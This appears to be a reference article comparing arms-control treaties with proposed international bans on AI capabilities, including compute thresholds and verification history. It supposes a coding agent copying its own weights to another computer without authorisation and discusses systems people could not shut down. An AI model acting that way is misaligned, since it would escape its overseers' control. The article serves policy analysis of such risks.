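# Arms control treaty prohibitions as precedents for categorical bans on AI capabilities

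## The weapons bans and the AI proposals that cite them

A categorical ban forbids something outright, without weighing harms and benefits case by case. Most states have renounced germ warfare, poison gas, nuclear tests and blinding lasers by treaty. Since 2025 a growing number of scientists, politicians and campaigners have asked governments for similar rules on artificial intelligence. They usually call these rules "red lines", meaning international prohibitions on AI uses, behaviours or capabilities too dangerous to allow, and they often cite the weapons treaties as proof that such rules are achievable. The strength of this evidence depends on which treaty they cite and which claim they use it to support.

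### Four precedents

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975. Its parties, now nearly 190 states, promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs and toxins for hostile purposes. The convention has no body to inspect them or verify compliance, and a party that suspects another of cheating can do little more than ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council.

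The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) opened for signature in 1993 and entered into force in 1997. Its 193 parties agree not to make, hold or use chemical weapons, and they must declare and destroy any they have. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, monitor the destruction and visit industrial plants.

Three treaties restrict nuclear testing. The Partial Test Ban Treaty, signed and in force in 1963, forbids tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. About 125 states belong to it, and each monitors the others with its own instruments. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, a bilateral agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1974 and brought into force in 1990, caps underground weapons tests at 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty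 of 1996 forbids all nuclear explosions, and a worldwide network of sensors already monitors for them. Although 178 states have ratified it, it is still not in force because all 44 states named in the treaty must ratify it, and nine of them, including the United States, China and Russia, have not.

The least known of these bans is Protocol IV to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a framework treaty whose protocols each deal with one kind of weapon. States adopted the protocol in 1995, it took effect in 1998, and about 110 states now belong to it. It bans the use and transfer of laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, and it has no inspectors either. It is interesting for AI because it is pre-emptive, meaning that states agreed to it before the weapon had come into general use.

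### Banning a use, a behaviour or a capability

Proposals for AI bans differ in what they would forbid. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, separates rules on how people use a system from rules on how the system behaves. A ban on AI mass surveillance in public spaces is a use ban, which forbids people from using a system for that purpose even if it is capable of it. A requirement that a model refuse all help with biological weapons, no matter who asks or how they phrase the request, is a behaviour ban, and the developer has to show before release that the model will comply. The post acknowledges that the developers of many current language models probably cannot show this.

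A capability ban forbids building or possessing a system that can do a particular thing, regardless of what its makers intend or how well it behaves. The clearest example is the proposed prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

The weapons treaties don't fit neatly under these headings. Protocol IV covers use and transfer. The test bans prohibit an activity that weapon designers need. The BWC and CWC come closest to a capability ban because they extend to development and possession, but only where the purpose is hostile, a qualification that matters a great deal for AI.

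### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The best-known appeal to these precedents is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the OPCW, which implements the chemical weapons ban. They ask governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026.

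The organisers endorse no particular list of prohibitions, but they give examples of uses and behaviours that could be banned. The uses are delegating nuclear launch decisions to AI, deploying weapons that kill people without meaningful human control, social scoring and mass surveillance, and passing an AI off as a human. The behaviours are the uncontrolled release of agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure by cyberattack, deploying systems that help anyone develop weapons of mass destruction, and developing systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without human authorisation. The organisers also list developing any system that people could not shut down immediately after losing control of it.

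The Call includes one or two capability bans among its bans on behaviours. The organisers explain behaviours as "what the AI systems can do", which describes capabilities, and their self-replication example would outlaw a system *capable* of copying itself whether or not it ever did. This matters for the argument from history because a precedent for banning a use gives weaker support for banning a capability than for banning another use.

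In the FAQ that accompanies the Call, the organisers argue that international red lines are possible and cite earlier agreements as evidence. States concluded the BWC and the 1970 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, at the height of the Cold War, and the organisers take this as proof that hostile states can cooperate. They cite the CWC for its verification body, which has overseen the destruction of all declared stockpiles, over 72,000 tonnes. They use the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty and the 2017 treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons to argue that middle powers and civil society can make binding law even when the biggest military powers don't take part. They also list the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances, a UN declaration on human cloning and the High Seas Treaty.

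This list includes only successes, and it is generous, since the cloning declaration is not binding. The organisers write that humanity has "consistently come together" when inaction would be catastrophic, but readers can't check "consistently" without seeing the cases where it did not. The FAQ leaves out the test bans, which would have supplied one, since the comprehensive treaty has still not entered into force after thirty years. It also leaves out Protocol IV, which is odder, because one might expect a campaign against future AI systems to cite a ban agreed before the weapon came into use.

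Some people in the same circle would rather use the old treaties directly than imitate them. At a closed session of 76 experts in London in December 2025, summarized in The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, several participants proposed to base any red line for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons on the CWC, BWC and NPT, with courts extending the old prohibitions to AI. They feared that a new treaty would be weaker. This argument is more modest than the FAQ's, and probably sounder, since it needs no analogy. But it applies only to what the treaties cover, and none of the three covers systems with "superhuman persuasion" abilities, whose release the participants also discussed barring.

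### The calls for a superintelligence treaty

Advocates of a ban on superintelligence itself vary a lot in how much they draw on the treaties. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, names no treaty in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (June 2026), which proposes a "trust but verify" regime similar to the handling of nuclear deterrence. His historical evidence is that people once dismissed nuclear non-proliferation too, and that nobody has detonated a nuclear weapon in conflict since 1945. But the second fact concerns use, and the number of nuclear-armed states rose from one to nine over the same eighty years, which is discouraging for a ban on possession. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, which Miotti published in *Time* in September 2026, stresses acting now instead of waiting for "another warning shot".

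Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, also uses nuclear weapons as a precedent without naming a treaty. In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* (2026), he argues that no state has an interest in a technology nobody can control, so all governments should in principle be able to agree on a ban. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) appeal just as broadly to the world's record of governing global risks, from nuclear weapons to infectious disease.

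The missing precedents, the test bans and Protocol IV, both appear in *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The draft treaty includes a discussion of precedent with its articles.

The drafters cite Protocol IV, the ban on blinding lasers, for the central prohibition. They use it as an example of preventing a threat from coming into existence, whereas the NPT, they observe, limits one that already exists. They admit that the example falls short, since Protocol IV would not stop anyone from testing such a laser or making one by accident.

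The drafters cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty's 150-kiloton cap as a precedent for settling a dispute with a numerical limit. Their draft sets limits on computing, called compute thresholds. It prohibits any training run above 10^24 arithmetic operations and requires advance reporting of runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The drafters would prefer to limit what a trained system can do, but they count operations because nobody can confidently predict a system's capabilities before training. The analogy is imperfect because better algorithms let the same amount of computing produce a more capable model each year, whereas a kiloton of yield was the same in 1990 as in 1974. For this reason, the drafters also want to ban research into more efficient methods and let an international agency revise the thresholds.

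The drafters make less use of the 1963 treaty. Its parties did not ban underground tests because they were hard to detect, and the drafters mention this when they consider registering the largest data centres first and the small ones later. They model the agency's three governing bodies on those of the OPCW, and short-notice inspections on those in the CWC.

A second detailed proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded. It uses the same 10^24 limit but puts the United States and China in charge. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, it might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If that is even roughly right, the Mine Ban Treaty is a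 poor guide for a superintelligence ban, however well it has worked against landmines, because a ban without the leading AI powers would miss the developers it was meant to stop. In a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher, the paper's first author, lists the NPT, the BWC, the CWC and the Montreal Protocol, but tells his audience to conclude only that states have done similar things "to some extent", not that a superintelligence treaty would be normal business.

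### Three claims in one

When campaigners say the weapons bans show that AI red lines are possible, they may mean that rivals can agree to a ban, that states will comply with one, or that a ban can come before the harm occurs. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

The claim that rivals can agree to a ban is the easiest to support. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty within a year of the Cuban missile crisis, and the BWC followed nine years later. But the parties may not have thought they were giving up much. The United States had already renounced biological weapons on its own in 1969, so it gave up little by joining the BWC. A halt to frontier AI would require both the United States and China to give up a technology they are racing to build.

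States don't always comply with the bans they sign, and the FAQ's two main examples have different records. The Soviet Union ran a vast secret germ-weapons programme after joining the BWC, so the treaty shows both that enemies can sign a ban and that a signatory may ignore it. Compliance with the CWC has been far better, but the claim about destroyed stockpiles covers only declared weapons, and Syria later showed that a state can keep weapons it hasn't declared.

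Three of the four treaties came after the things they ban had already done harm. Armies used poison gas on a huge scale in the First World War, some eighty years before the CWC took effect. Nuclear tests had been scattering fallout for eighteen years before the 1963 test ban, and Japan spread plague in China decades before the BWC. Only Protocol IV came before the harm, and it covered a narrow class of weapon that armies could do without. Opponents of superintelligence need a precedent for this kind of early ban most, because they believe there may be no second chance after the first disaster, yet most of them don't mention Protocol IV.

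### Where matters stood in December 2026

The Global Call's organisers had outlined a plan to meet their deadline. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July 2026, was to end with a document setting out clear and verifiable red lines. By December, either a General Assembly resolution or a joint statement by willing ministers would open the way to treaty negotiations. Even if every step had succeeded, the plan would have produced only an invitation to negotiate, not the enforceable agreement the Call demands.

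On 23 September, France convened the first UN Security Council meeting to deal specifically with the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, advised the Council to begin with narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. This would be a ban on use, and the BWC arguably contains it already, since it forbids making such weapons by any means. At the General Assembly, national leaders called for pacing, coordination and capacity-building. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed these calls on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, but wanted practical solutions. Days later, ministers and UN officials urged states to begin negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons at the CCW's review conference in November,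 according to the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026).

National legislators have proposed stronger measures than the diplomats have. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes bills in the United States and Britain to ban superintelligence, and *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (Axios, 2026) reports that under the senator's plan the United States would work with other countries to prevent its development worldwide. The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary, so it belongs with the safety pledges that AI companies made in Seoul in 2024, not with the treaties. Scher and colleagues (2026) still wrote in the July version of their proposal that the political will for an international halt did not exist. The Global Call's deadline is 31 December.

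## What the treaty texts prohibit, and how the wording fits AI

Suppose a company trains a general coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software with little supervision. To copy itself, the agent would have to find the file that holds its weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine how it behaves), send the file to another computer and run it there. System administrators do similar tasks every day, so an agent that is good at ordinary computer work may well be able to copy itself, even though nobody built it to do that.

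The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* includes an example red line that would prohibit the development and deployment of systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". This would ban a capability, which weapons treaties mostly don't do. Their drafters used four methods. They banned weapons by purpose, banned them by what they were designed to do, prohibited observable events, and set numerical limits. Event bans and numerical limits are much closer to the campaigners' wording than the other two.

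### Banning by purpose

Article I of the BWC covers biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes such as making vaccines. Article II of the CWC counts all toxic chemicals and their precursors (the ingredients used to make them) as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. It bans everything in a category unless someone holds it for a permitted purpose.

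The method suits dual-use materials, which have both peaceful and harmful applications. Phosgene killed more soldiers than any other gas in the First World War, and manufacturers now need it to make plastics. Banning it only for poisoning people keeps open the factories that a total ban would close. The CWC's permitted purposes include industry, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement. Police may therefore use tear gas on rioters, but an army that uses it as a method of warfare breaks the convention.

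A state can't avoid the Chemical Weapons Convention's prohibition just by declaring a permitted purpose, because the exception holds only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Ten tonnes of sarin, for example, would be too much for medical research.

The CWC also has three schedules, or lists, of chemicals. Under Article II, these serve verification by determining what governments must declare and what inspectors may visit. A chemical doesn't have to be listed to be banned as a weapon. Chlorine is on none of the schedules, but it is a chemical weapon when someone fills a bomb with it to gas people.

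An AI rule drafted like this would allow the coding agent, however skilled it became at copying itself, because its developer wants it to write software, which is a peaceful purpose. The clause on types and quantities might help a little, since a regulator could object that a coding agent doesn't need access to its own weights, just as a dye factory doesn't need sarin. But limits on quantity would mean little for software, because anyone with one copy can make a thousand. And supporters of the red line worry about a system that copies itself when nobody wanted it to, in which case there is no forbidden purpose.

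### Banning by design

Protocol IV, the *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995), is narrower still. Its ban covers only lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, whether as their only combat function or one of several. States may still build and store these lasers. Article 3 also exempts blinding that is "an incidental or collateral effect" of legitimate military laser use, including use against optical equipment. For example, aiming a laser at a tank's gunsight does not violate the protocol even if it blinds the gunner.

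Applied to AI, this wording would ban systems specifically designed to copy themselves without authorisation. That includes a computer worm, which has hardly any other function. The coding agent would fall outside the ban, both because nobody designed it to replicate and because any copying it did would be incidental to its work.

"Specifically designed" is also a worse test for AI than for lasers. An engineer chooses a laser's wavelength and power, so an investigator can infer much about the intended target from the hardware. Developers of a large AI model choose the data and the training method, but they discover much of what the system can do only afterwards.

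Article 2 of the protocol would be more useful here than the prohibition. It requires states to take "all feasible precautions" against blinding people with any laser system, including legal ones. A similar duty on AI developers to guard against self-replication would apply to the coding agent. However, campaigners for red lines want something stricter than a duty of care.

### Banning an event

The test bans mostly apply regardless of an explosion's purpose or the device's design. In the 1963 *Test Ban Treaty*, the parties undertake not to carry out "any nuclear weapon test explosion, or any other nuclear explosion" anywhere except underground. The comprehensive treaty of 1996, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026), applies the same wording to every environment. Because of the words "any other", a state that set off a nuclear device to dig a canal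 would breach the 1996 treaty just as if it had tested a warhead.

The 1974 threshold treaty lacks those words, so its negotiators had to make up for their absence. Its cap applies to any "underground nuclear weapon test", but Article III exempts explosions for peaceful purposes, which the Soviet Union was still carrying out. *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, which the Ford White House released in 1976, explains that this was difficult because a peaceful nuclear explosive uses essentially the same technology as a bomb. After 18 months of talks, the two governments agreed on a companion treaty with the same 150-kiloton limit for peaceful explosions. They used location to decide which rules applied. Every underground explosion at a declared weapons test site counts as a weapon test, and every one elsewhere falls under the rules for peaceful explosions.

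States could write an AI rule on this model in two ways. The first is to forbid the act, so that any AI system that copied itself without authorisation would put its host state in violation. The coding agent would then be legal until it copied itself, which is too late for people who fear losing control of such a system. Drafters would also have to define the act. Coding agents often start further instances of themselves to split up a job, and drafters would have to decide whether that is replication and whether a user who asked for the job has authorised it.

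Alternatively, states could forbid large training runs, the earlier step that produces the ability. This would cover the coding agent if its training was large enough, whatever its developer intended. It would also work more like the test bans, since a test is a step towards a weapon and designers who can't test have trouble proving that a new design works. The BWC and CWC cover more stages of a weapon's life, but they exempt anything with an innocent purpose, and the campaigners want to stop some systems that have one. The test bans are therefore the closest model for drafting a capability ban.

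The uranium bomb that destroyed Hiroshima used an untested design, and South Africa later built six bombs without a confirmed nuclear test. Nuclear test bans let states with tested designs keep their arsenals, and a training ban would likewise leave existing models in place. Scher and colleagues therefore add a limit on post-training, the further training of a finished model. They would prohibit post-training above 10^23 operations for models that predate their agreement. They concede that nobody can stop people from using models whose weights are already public.

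### Kilotons and operations

Compute thresholds already appear in law. The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the frontier AI law California passed in 2025 uses a threshold of 10^26. Developers above these thresholds face duties such as reporting serious incidents, not a ban, and under the EU act they may argue that their model doesn't pose a systemic risk.

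The proposed treaties contain bans. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements and finds numbers in four of them, those by Scher and colleagues, Al Ramiah and colleagues, Miotti, and Aguirre.

| Proposal | Bans training above (operations) | Licenses or monitors training above | Bans computing speeds above (operations per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 | none given |
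| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | none given | none given |
| Miotti | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^19 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^20 |

The lowest and highest bans differ by a factor of a thousand. The same gap in a nuclear treaty would separate a limit of 150 kilotons from one of 150 megatons, which is three times the yield of the largest bomb ever exploded. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the largest training runs so far at probably more than 10^26 operations. Scher and colleagues would thus require developers to cut their largest runs by a factor of at least a hundred, while Miotti and Aguirre would leave them room to grow. Scher and colleagues set their monitoring threshold at 10^22 operations, high enough that hobbyists won't cross it by accident. Sixteen H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip, would take about a week to reach that threshold and roughly two years to reach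 the ban.

Better training methods weaken any limit set in training operations, whereas a 150-kiloton limit keeps covering the same explosions. If training becomes *g* times as efficient every year, a capability that takes *C* operations today will take *C*/*g*^*t* after *t* years. Assuming a threefold improvement each year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^26/27, or about 3.7 × 10^24, after three years. It would fall below a ban threshold of 10^24 a little more than a year later.

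Threefold is within the wide range of estimates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that found improvements of two to six times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for models that matched earlier ones with less computing, and found reductions of 2 to 400 times, with a median of about tenfold a year, though according to the paper the data are few and the method is unreliable. If a capability takes 10^26 operations today, the computing it needs would take more than six years to fall below 10^24 at a twofold rate, about two and a half years at sixfold, and two years at tenfold. These figures rest on data up to 2025, and any acceleration since would shorten the times.

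Efficiency may also improve unevenly. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the gains it measured, on a logarithmic scale and at 2023 levels of computing, to one change, the switch to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. If gains come in jumps like that, a treaty can't keep up by lowering its threshold by a fixed percentage each year, and somebody needs the power to revise the threshold at short notice.

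The paper also finds that efficiency gains depend on scale. An earlier estimate was 22,000-fold over a decade, or about 2.7-fold a year, but for runs of around 10^16 operations the ten-year gain may be as small as 20-fold. This is only weak evidence that a low cap would also slow efficiency gains for runs near the limit, because even the strictest proposed ban sets that limit a hundred million times higher.

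Successive training runs on the same model also add up, unlike separate explosions. The 1976 treaty let engineers set off a group of peaceful explosions totalling 1,500 kilotons as long as none exceeded 150, because ten 150-kiloton bombs are not equivalent to one of 1,500. But ten training runs of 10^24 operations amount to one run of 10^25, so a compute rule has to count all the training that has gone into a model, including training by previous owners. Even that count misses the gains users get by letting a finished model compute for longer on each problem.

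Kilotons were also an imperfect measure of danger. The Ford White House considered the link between the yield of tested warheads and first-strike capability, the ability to destroy an enemy's weapons before they can be launched, particularly significant. Against a hardened missile silo, halving a warhead's miss distance has as much effect as multiplying its yield by eight. As guidance improved, a 150-kiloton warhead became a greater threat to silos, but the treaty limit stayed the same. Still, yield directly measured one component of the harm, while a compute threshold is a guess about what a given amount of training will produce, and that guess goes out of date much faster.

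### What the BWC and CWC already cover

Some of what the campaigners want is already law. The BWC applies to toxins "whatever their origin or method of production", and the CWC has nearly the same phrase for toxic chemicals, so a new nerve agent invented by an AI model is as illegal as sarin. Both treaties also ban development, so a government can break them before producing anything. Neither treaty defines when designing a molecule on a computer becomes developing a weapon.

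An experiment that Urbina and colleagues published in 2022 shows how much the prohibition depends on purpose. They adjusted a commercial drug-discovery model to favour toxicity, and it generated tens of thousands of molecules that it predicted to be highly toxic, some related to known chemical warfare agents. They did this to expose a risk, which is permitted research. A defence ministry that ran the same software to choose its next nerve agent would, on any natural reading, be developing a chemical weapon.

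The model would be legal in either case. It is neither a toxic chemical nor a precursor, and the CWC's category of equipment covers only items "specifically designed for use directly in connection with" the employment of chemical munitions and devices. Both treaties prohibit helping others to acquire the weapons, which would cover a government that knowingly lent its model to another state's poison-gas programme, but not a company that sells a general model that is good at chemistry to anyone who pays.

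The treaties therefore do not cover models that merely could help someone make such weapons. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* would close this gap by prohibiting the release of any system that helps people make them. This wording is loose, since a chemistry textbook also helps people do this. A usable rule would have to specify how much a model may add to what a person could do without it.

The OPCW (2026) addressed the problem in March, in a report by a working group of 15 experts. Making chemical weapons used to require tacit knowledge that chemists acquire through years of troubleshooting, and the group finds that AI tools for planning a synthesis can lower this barrier. Some vendors sell these tools with little or no check on the buyer. The organisers of the Global Call suggest that the group's work could form the basis of red lines, but the group notes that the OPCW "does not have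 a mandate to provide governance for the misuse of ...". None of its 16 recommendations would prohibit a model. The group wants the OPCW's staff to keep a list of vendors and alert them to the risks, build partnerships with AI developers and journals, and describe signs of misuse so that national authorities can recognise them, such as unusual queries on synthesis platforms or anonymous access for sensitive queries.

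The working group is also concerned that the schedules omit thousands of chemicals that resemble known warfare agents and may be as lethal, and that AI could find ways to make the known agents from unlisted ingredients. It proposes that the OPCW use the same tools to find these gaps first. The gaps affect what states have to declare but not what the treaty prohibits, because the general purpose criterion also covers unlisted chemicals.

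Specialists differ on how urgent the problem is. *Artificial Intelligence, Non-Proliferation and Disarmament* (Reinhold, Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues, 2025) argues that regulation is needed to prevent chemical misuse, but on biological weapons it puts more emphasis on getting better evidence of what AI adds to the risk.

### From states to companies

Treaties bind states, but private companies build most of the leading AI models. The CWC's prohibitions apply to companies through national law. Under Article VII, each party must forbid everyone on its territory to do what the convention forbids the state to do, with criminal penalties that also cover its citizens abroad. Each party also sets up a National Authority, according to the OPCW's guidance on implementation. The OPCW's checklist for legislators includes a duty on companies to give this body the information the state needs for its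 declarations.

The other treaties have less detailed provisions for implementation. Article IV of the BWC requires each state to take "any necessary measures" to prohibit and prevent the banned activities within its territory, but lets the state choose them. The parties to the 1963 test ban undertake "to prohibit, to prevent, and not to carry out" explosions, and the first two verbs cover private parties. Protocol IV has no such clause. It deals with armies, so its wording would be a poor template for a treaty about companies.

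National laws of this kind can apply surprisingly broadly. American prosecutors used the statute that implements the CWC against Carol Anne Bond, who had spread irritant chemicals on the car door, mailbox and doorknob of a former friend who had had an affair with her husband. Her purpose was not peaceful, so the chemicals were chemical weapons on a literal reading of the statute. The Supreme Court threw out the conviction in 2014, holding that Congress had not meant the law to cover such a local crime.

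They can also be missing altogether. In September 2024, 27 years after the convention took effect, the OPCW (2024) reported that 164 of its 193 parties had implementing legislation, but only 128 had laws covering all the initial measures. The other 29 had either passed no law or not reported one.

Governments would also enforce an AI treaty through domestic law. The Global Call's organisers expect them to license advanced systems, require safety audits and punish violations. Criminal courts routinely judge purpose, so a ban based on purpose is easy to turn into a statute. A law against developing a system "capable of" copying itself would be harder on the accused, because a company may discover the ability only after training. The same agent may also be able to copy itself on one firm's servers but not on another's, where engineers have restricted access to the weights. A compute threshold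 has its faults, but a company can check before training whether it will exceed the limit.

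## How compliance was checked and where it failed

Governments have learned of violations of weapons bans from physical traces, records of declared sites and injured victims. Where they had little such evidence, they depended on defectors.

### Germ weapons without inspectors

The Soviet Union ratified the BWC in 1975. It had already set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian network of institutes and factories that worked on anthrax, smallpox, plague and Marburg virus for the military. The network grew to tens of thousands of employees at dozens of sites, and foreign inspectors had no right to visit any of the sites.

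The first sign of the Soviet biological weapons programme came in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the programme's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson et al.) did not appear until 1994. It showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

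Inspectors did better in Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN teams found that Iraq had imported nearly 40 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient in which bacteria multiply, far more than its hospitals could use. Iraq couldn't explain the surplus, and in 1995 it admitted having made germ weapons. But the inspectors had powers that the Security Council had forced Iraq to accept after its defeat.

Negotiators spent six years on a protocol that would have added declarations, visits and investigations to the BWC. The United States rejected it in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose military and commercial secrets. In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) expect a similar trade-off for AI, with states accepting intrusive checks only in proportion to the danger they perceive.

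Verification returned to the agenda in 2022, when a review conference set up a working group to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). The group's final session is due to open in Geneva on 7 December 2026, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that by late August delegates had agreed, at least provisionally, on 93.5 per cent of the draft report. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes controls on the transfer of biological materials and technology as still deeply contested. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement the whole process "risks imploding".

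Even if adopted, the draft would not authorize inspections. It covers two new mechanisms, one for scientific advice and one for international cooperation, and lists topics for further talks on verification. In September 2025, President Trump promised an American-led effort to build an AI verification system for the convention. AI could help states compare and interpret the information they already share, but as Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* points out, it can't create a verification regime that the parties have not agreed to.

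### Declared and undeclared chemicals

The CWC gives inspectors much more information, because each party also declares its former weapons plants and the industrial sites that handle certain chemicals. OPCW inspectors checked the weapons against these declarations and watched technicians burn or neutralise them. The United States destroyed the last of the 72,000 declared tonnes in July 2023, eleven years after the extended deadline. In a normal year inspectors also visit more than 200 industrial sites and compare the equipment and records with the owners' declarations.

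Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a party that suspects another of hiding undeclared weapons can demand a challenge inspection anywhere on that state's territory. The accused state can get as little as 12 hours' notice and can't refuse. No party has demanded one. If inspectors searched the wrong building and found nothing, the accuser would be embarrassed and might face a challenge in return.

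Syria joined the convention in 2013, weeks after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other states helped to remove and destroy. In April 2017 sarin killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. Investigators from the UN and the OPCW found impurities in the samples that matched a precursor from the stockpile Syria had given up, which helped them trace the sarin to chemicals it had kept. Russia then vetoed the renewal of the joint investigation. OPCW members set up their own team, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. After the Assad government fell in December 2024, the OPCW said that more than 100 sites might have been connected with chemical weapons, several times as many as Syria had declared.

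In September 2017 the OPCW certified that Russia had destroyed its whole declared stockpile, nearly 40,000 tonnes. Less than six months later, attackers whom Britain linked to Russian military intelligence put Novichok, a Soviet-designed nerve agent, on the front-door handle of Sergei Skripal, a former spy living in Salisbury. He survived, but Dawn Sturgess, a local woman, died after her partner found the counterfeit perfume bottle used to carry the poison. A related agent nearly killed the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2020. In both cases, laboratories identified the poison in samples from the victims. Routine inspection could hardly have prevented either attack, since states added Novichoks to the schedules only in 2019 and a lethal amount is small enough to carry in a pocket.

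### Listening for explosions

Nuclear tests are easier to detect because they shake the ground and often leak radioactive gas. But in the dispute over the 1974 threshold treaty, some analysts misread a signal that everyone could detect.

American analysts estimated the yields of Soviet tests from the magnitude of the seismic waves that reached stations abroad. Magnitude *m* rises with yield *Y* roughly as *m* = *a* + *b* log₁₀ *Y*, where *b* is about 0.75 and *a* depends on the rock. The hot rock under the Nevada test site absorbs more of the wave than the old, cold rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan, so the same explosion registers more strongly in Kazakhstan. An analyst who overlooked a magnitude difference of 0.3 between the sites would overestimate the yield by a factor of 10^(0.3/0.75), or about 2.5, and mistake a legal 150-kiloton test for an illegal one of 375 kilotons.

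The Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of likely violations. *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) attributed these claims to the geological error. The seven largest Soviet tests between 1976 and 1982 all had nearly identical yields, close to 150 kilotons, as one would expect from a state testing up to the limit. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its own test site. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits these joint experiments with the treaty's ratification in December 1990.

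The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has a much better detection system. Of the 337 monitoring facilities planned, 307 are working. They detect vibrations in the ground, oceans and air, and sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. They detected all six of North Korea's tests between 2006 and 2017. According to the *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (2026), the network, which the CTBTO runs, can detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3 per cent of the Hiroshima yield.

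The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans even the smallest explosion that involves a self-sustaining chain reaction. For explosions below 500 tonnes, its parties were supposed to rely on consultations and on-site inspections, which can begin only when the treaty enters into force. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, partly because opponents doubted that anyone could detect small tests. The lack of US ratification is now one of the reasons the treaty is not in force and inspections cannot begin.

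In February 2026, the United States accused China of setting off a nuclear explosion near its Lop Nur test site on 22 June 2020 and muffling it by exploding the device in a large underground cavity, a technique called decoupling. Floyd (2026) confirmed that the monitoring network had recorded two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, but said that their cause could not be assessed with confidence from these data alone. China denied the charge, and its ambassador in Vienna cited Floyd's earlier statement that the network had found nothing consistent with a nuclear test (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026).

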